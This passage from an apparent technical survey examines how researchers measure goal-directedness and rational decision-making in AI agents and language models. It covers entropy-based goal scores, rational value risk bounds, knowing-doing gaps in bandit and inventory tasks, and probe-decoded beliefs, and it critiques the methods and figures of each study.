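An AI that had learned the second model would switch treatments, and an observer couldn't have predicted this from its training behaviour. If the first model is true, the switch lowers the success rate from 80% to 20%, although the AI chose correctly given what it had learned. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact conditions under which training behaviour rules out a choice in the new environment, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

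### Measuring goal-directedness

A weaker question is whether a policy looks as though it is pursuing a particular goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, answer it by how well the goal predicts the policy's actions. They compare the policy with softmax agents that pursue the goal with different strengths $\beta$, and keep the $\beta$ that predicts best. If $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax agent and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the score is

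$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\right],$$

which is the improvement over predicting actions at random. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best softmax prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69. Because the method fits $\beta$ separately for each goal, changing the units of the reward doesn't change the score, which avoids the main problem with using $\beta$ itself as a measure of rationality.

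A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving worse-than-random policies a negative score, but they don't adopt the change. Without it, a high score shows that the policy is systematically related to the goal, but not that it serves the goal.

The score can also differ between policies that all have zero regret. In a windy version of a cliff-walking task, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

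When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. If that set includes goals about the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as always guessing A fits the goal of saying "A". The researchers therefore look for goals defined on other variables, such as the agent's position. The result depends on that choice and on where the agent has been. For example, a tester who saw only CoinRun's training levels would have had trouble telling whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

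Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A tennis player who wins might have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin, and such refinements have no natural end. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. This is a strong objection to searching for unknown goals, but it matters less when a designer has specified the goal and wants to know how fully the agent pursues it.

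Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, study that case and try to separate effort from ability. They score an agent's return on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 1, for the best return it could get by fully using its abilities. In one task, they asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. A model whose towers average 16.6 cm scores 0.67 if random towers average 15 cm and full use of its measuring ability would give an average of 17.4 cm. To find the best return a model's abilities allow, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated an agent that used all of them fully.

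Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. The models often fell short because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task, although they could estimate heights well when that was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. The method also assumes that performance on separate skills predicts what an agent can do when it has to combine them. If combining skills is itself difficult, the score counts a lack of ability as a lack of effort.

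An agent may also pursue its goal efficiently while acting on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore evaluates an agent's actions against both its internal beliefs and the true state of its environment.

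## Measurements on language models

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning and then deploy them with frozen weights, so an assessor can also ask how much value their choices lose. Qian and He, who co-wrote the rational risk gap paper with Storkey, ask this in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (June 2026). They argue that a model trained towards the right values can still fail to produce the answers those values favour.

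### A whole answer as one decision

Qian and He treat a complete answer as a single action. The model reads a question, writes out some reasoning and gives a final answer. A verifier compares this answer with a reference answer and returns an outcome $o$, such as "correct" or "win", and a utility function $U$ turns the outcome into a number from 0 to 1. The model and its settings, such as how random its sampling is, make up a reasoning strategy $d$. If $d^{\circ}$ is the rational strategy, the rational value risk is

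$$\mathcal{R}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\circ}}[U(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[U(o)].$$

This is regret for a one-step task. Formally, the rational strategy is the one with the highest expected utility that any setting of the network's weights could give. This definition is close to bounded optimality, but the experiments use simpler stand-ins.

To estimate the risk, an assessor takes $M$ questions, samples $K$ answers to each from both strategies, and asks the verifier to judge each answer $L$ times. The estimated risk is the average utility over all verdicts on the rational strategy's answers, $\bar{U}^{\circ}$, minus the average over all verdicts on the model's own answers, $\bar{U}$:

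$$\hat{\mathcal{R}} = \bar{U}^{\circ} - \bar{U}.$$

The estimate can be off because the questions are only a sample, because the model might have answered differently, and because a verifier that is itself a language model may change its verdict. Hoeffding's inequality limits each of these errors, which gives Theorem 1. Write $c$ for $\sqrt{2\log(6/\delta)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

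$$|\hat{\mathcal{R}} - \mathcal{R}| \leq \frac{c}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{MK}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{MKL}}.$$

The last term disappears if the verifier always gives the same verdict, as a program checking a number does.

MathArena, the hardest benchmark in the paper, has 60 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, with 64 answers sampled for each. At 95% confidence, the first term is 0.40 and the second is 0.05, so the estimate could be off by up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling more answers would barely reduce this margin, because the first term depends only on the number of problems.

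A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Averaging the 64 answers to each question gives 60 independent averages, so Hoeffding's inequality is needed only once. If the rational utility is fixed at 1, each average also lies between 0 and 1, a narrower range than the −1 to 1 that the proof allows for.

| Benchmark | Questions | Theorem 1, 95% confidence | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena (competition problems) | 60 | ±0.45 | ±0.18 |
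| UltraFeedback (conversation, three verdicts per answer) | 300 | ±0.21 | ±0.16 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | ±0.10 | ±0.04 |

The bound in Theorem 1 contains no unknown constants, unlike the gap bound of Qian and colleagues, which came to 48.8 in a task where the largest possible loss was 10. An assessor can therefore calculate the Theorem 1 bound before running anything. But it is simpler because it covers only new questions from the same distribution and has no term for a change of environment. Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.042 on GSM8K, so Theorem 1 limits its risk on new questions from that distribution to about 0.14. Its risk was 0.885 on MathArena, which the paper treats as the deployment test.

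The theorem also assumes that the questions are independent random draws. Competition organisers choose problems to make a balanced set, so it is unclear what larger population the 60 problems represent.

### The scores of June 2026

The main comparison uses four open models, all from 2024. These are their estimated risks, with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judging the two conversation benchmarks:

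| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.122 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| GSM8K | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| MATH (algebra problems) | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.062 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.569 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.270 |
| MathArena | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

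The paper's text mistakenly gives Qwen2.5-7B's utility on UltraFeedback, 0.504, as its risk. Qian and He also tested newer models on MathArena, though stronger ones have come out since. The risk was 0.414 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.510 for GPT-5.2. They take these results as support for their first hypothesis, that rational value risk is widespread.

Their second hypothesis is that alignment training reduces the risk without removing it. They followed Tülu-3-8B through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model's risk on MATH was 0.724 after the first stage, 0.361 after the second and 0.342 after the third, but its risk on MathArena stayed at about 0.99. After the first stage, its average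 utility on AlpacaEval was only 0.020, so it lost nearly every comparison. A formatting fault could produce a score that low, and would make later training look more effective than it was.

The third hypothesis concerns how the model is run. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Raising the number of votes from 2 to 32 cut the risk on MATH from 0.451 to 0.212 for Llama and from 0.094 to 0.039 for Qwen2.5-7B. Temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, had little effect on risk for Qwen and Tülu, but raising it from 0 to 1 increased Llama's risk on MATH from 0.344 to 0.530. The paper nonetheless concludes that temperature has little effect.

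The fourth hypothesis is that a longer chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, helps, but each added token helps less. Tülu's risk on GSM8K was 0.858 with no reasoning, 0.152 with 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.123 with 2,048. On MathArena the risk stayed high at every length tested, but 2,048 tokens is short for a competition problem. The main experiments allowed only 1,024 tokens, so their MathArena scores partly reflect that limit.

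### Stand-ins for a rational answer

Nobody knows the best possible reply to a conversational prompt, so Qian and He use replies from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in. On UltraFeedback these replies had an average utility of 0.713 against the reference answers, where 1 would mean winning every time, so they often lost or tied. Wherever they lost, repeating the reference answer would have earned a tie, so the true risk is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate could also be biased upward, because the judge and the stand-in belong to the same model family. Qian and He acknowledge that more verdicts from the same judge can't correct this bias.

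In a second version of the conversation tests, each model judged its own replies and the stand-in's, and the risks were much smaller. On AlpacaEval they were 0.007 for Tülu and −0.002 for Qwen2.5-72B, both indistinguishable from zero. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own writing. But the paper's goal was to measure how far a model falls short of values it has already learned, and the model's own judgements may be closer to those values than another model's. If so, these two models did about as well as the stand-in by their own values, and the larger risks under the outside judge include some disagreement about values.

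On tasks with a known answer, the paper sets the rational utility to 1, because a rational reasoner would give the correct answer. The risk is then one minus the average score, so ranking models by risk is the same as ranking them by accuracy. Savage's bet on a remote digit of π would be such a task, and a model that couldn't calculate the digit within its token limit would count as irrational. The risk also rises with difficulty, as it would if it measured lack of ability. Llama's risk rose from 0.211 on the easiest MATH problems to 0.792 on the hardest.

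More than half of Llama's measured risk on MATH came from responses that did not put a final answer in the required box, whether it ignored the formatting instruction or ran out of tokens. These made up 27.7% of its responses, and another 25.2% were wrong.

Qian and He could best reply that a mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it, so ignorance of the facts is a poor excuse for a wrong answer. Their third experiment also gives evidence that Llama had some of the ability it needed. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 leaves the weights unchanged and takes no extra computation, yet it removes 0.186 of the 0.530 risk on MATH. Voting among 32 answers removes 0.318, at 32 times the computation. At least 0.318 of the risk was therefore avoidable without changing the model, which supports the paper's thesis better than the table of scores does. The remaining 0.212 could be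 due to inability. On MathArena, neither change made much difference, so those scores give little reason to call the small models irrational rather than weak.

An assessor can also set the standard according to each model's ability. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model only if the model got at least one of the ten attempts wrong. When they then offered a calculator or a search engine, the models' decisions about whether to use it departed from this standard on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions.

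These figures, from May 2026, do not measure regret. Most of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were calls to a calculator it didn't need, and an unnecessary call may barely reduce the reward. The threshold is also strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten.

### Stating the better action and taking another

A more direct test of irrationality is to have the model work out what it should do and then see whether it does it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, where they gave Gemma2 27B a bandit task with buttons as arms and 50 presses. They told it to use UCB, an algorithm that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for buttons pressed less often, so untried buttons come first. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and choose a button.

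The model identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

This measurement comes closer to the knowledge-relative standard because it compares the action with information the model has just written down, so it doesn't fault a model for not knowing which button has the highest average reward. But it uses UCB to determine the correct action, and UCB isn't the Bayes-optimal policy. The fiftieth press is the last, so nothing learned from it can improve a later choice, and the best familiar button may be a better choice than the one UCB recommends. The figures therefore show failures to follow a stated method, some of which may not have reduced the reward.

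Fine-tuning the smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning lowered their regret. The share of buttons that the 2B model tried also rose by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. When the agents instead had to try every button once at the start, even the 27B model, which had not been fine-tuned, came close to UCB's performance.

Later studies differ on whether models fail mainly at knowing the right action or at taking it. *PaperGuide* (January 2026) repeated the test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model identified the right button in only 13.7% of steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those, not far above the 33% expected from random pressing. A version fine-tuned for reading papers reached 16.5% and 50.3%. Both models failed mostly at calculating which button was right.

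In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), a model repeatedly chose which of two other agents to delegate to. Its cumulative regret was 13.5 when it was given only the UCB formula, and 9.9 when a calculator supplied the scores. The UCB algorithm itself had a regret of 9.8, so the model had no trouble acting on scores it was given.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that propose batches of experiments. Reasoning models wrote that they intended to explore, but this stated intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, so the paper calls the problem a gap between intention and ability. If so, a model's written plan to explore doesn't show that it knew which experiments would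 achieve that.

### Agents and a reference with the same information

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test that comes close to the knowledge-relative standard for a whole task. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden factors, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, drift between good and bad states. The agent sees only noisy signs of these factors. Each week it must place an order and write down what it thinks is happening.

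The reference policy sees the same symptoms. It updates exact probabilities for the six factors, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest of a short list of actions. A simple rule that ignores the symptoms and restocks to a fixed level serves as the lower reference. The skill score is the share of the cost difference between these two that the agent recovers. In one run the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, so its skill was $562/2{,}169$, or 0.26. The full results date from July 2026:

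| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed the problems about equally well, usually within a week, but their costs differed greatly. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion, but then counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with so many emergency measures that they cost more than the closure would have. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mostly in how they acted on the problems.

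That is plausible, but naming a problem is a small part of knowing about it. The detection score doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that named all six factors every week would get 100%. The reference also uses the exact probability that congestion will last another week, while the models got only a general description, so some of the shortfall may come from missing information. Negative skill is harder to explain this way, because a manager who estimated average demand and ignored everything else could have come close to the simple rule. The researchers ran each model only once on each of the 50 scenarios.

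They also report that shelves ran empty 24 to 34% of the time in weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem. This is a poor measure of failure to act on a diagnosis. For every model, shelves were empty less often in troubled weeks it had failed to diagnose, because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand.

### Beliefs read from inside the network

A model's stated beliefs may be incomplete, so some researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) uses probes to decode the beliefs of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a grid world. It then splits the model's regret into what the chosen action loses compared with the best action under the decoded belief, and what the agent would gain by knowing the true state. This is the same kind of split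 as that between avoidable loss and loss from ignorance.

The avoidable part averaged 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The part due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more certain.

The numbers depend on preferences that the researchers inferred from the model's own choices. Those preferences predicted only 29.2% of unseen actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The 0.467 is therefore measured against preferences that predict the model's actions poorly. It is also doubtful that the model was uncertain, because the whole grid was in the prompt and the model may know the agent's position even if a probe can't find it.

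The same study does support using written reasoning as evidence, since what the model wrote evidently influenced what it did, at least in this setting. When the researchers gave the model one situation together with reasoning it had written for another, the probability of the action that fitted that reasoning was 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action it had originally chosen.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open models playing games with hidden information, including a simplified version of poker. The probes usually recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models could state them. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. However, the researchers trained the probes on the true answers, so a decoded belief is the most accurate information such a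 probe can extract, and the model may have no way to use it.

Newer and larger models seem to have a smaller gap between their judgments and their actions, although the comparisons use different tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (June 2026) measured how often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus how often it acted correctly but judged wrongly. On tasks that required outside tools, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) found that models' diagnoses carried information about patients that their stated probabilities lacked, though the strongest models' diagnoses added little. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) found that a single inferred belief predicts the varied decisions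 of highly capable models well and those of weaker models poorly.

An agent that acts rationally on its beliefs can still do badly if they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them, so it would earn about nothing on average by accepting every contract and about 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model was overconfident. GPT-4.1 still made almost no profit by the ninth contract, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more.

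GPT-4.1 passes a test that compares its actions only with its stated beliefs, but it fails the knowledge-relative standard. That standard depends on the evidence the model has, and GPT-4.1 had the record of its earlier failures in front of it each time it accepted another contract.
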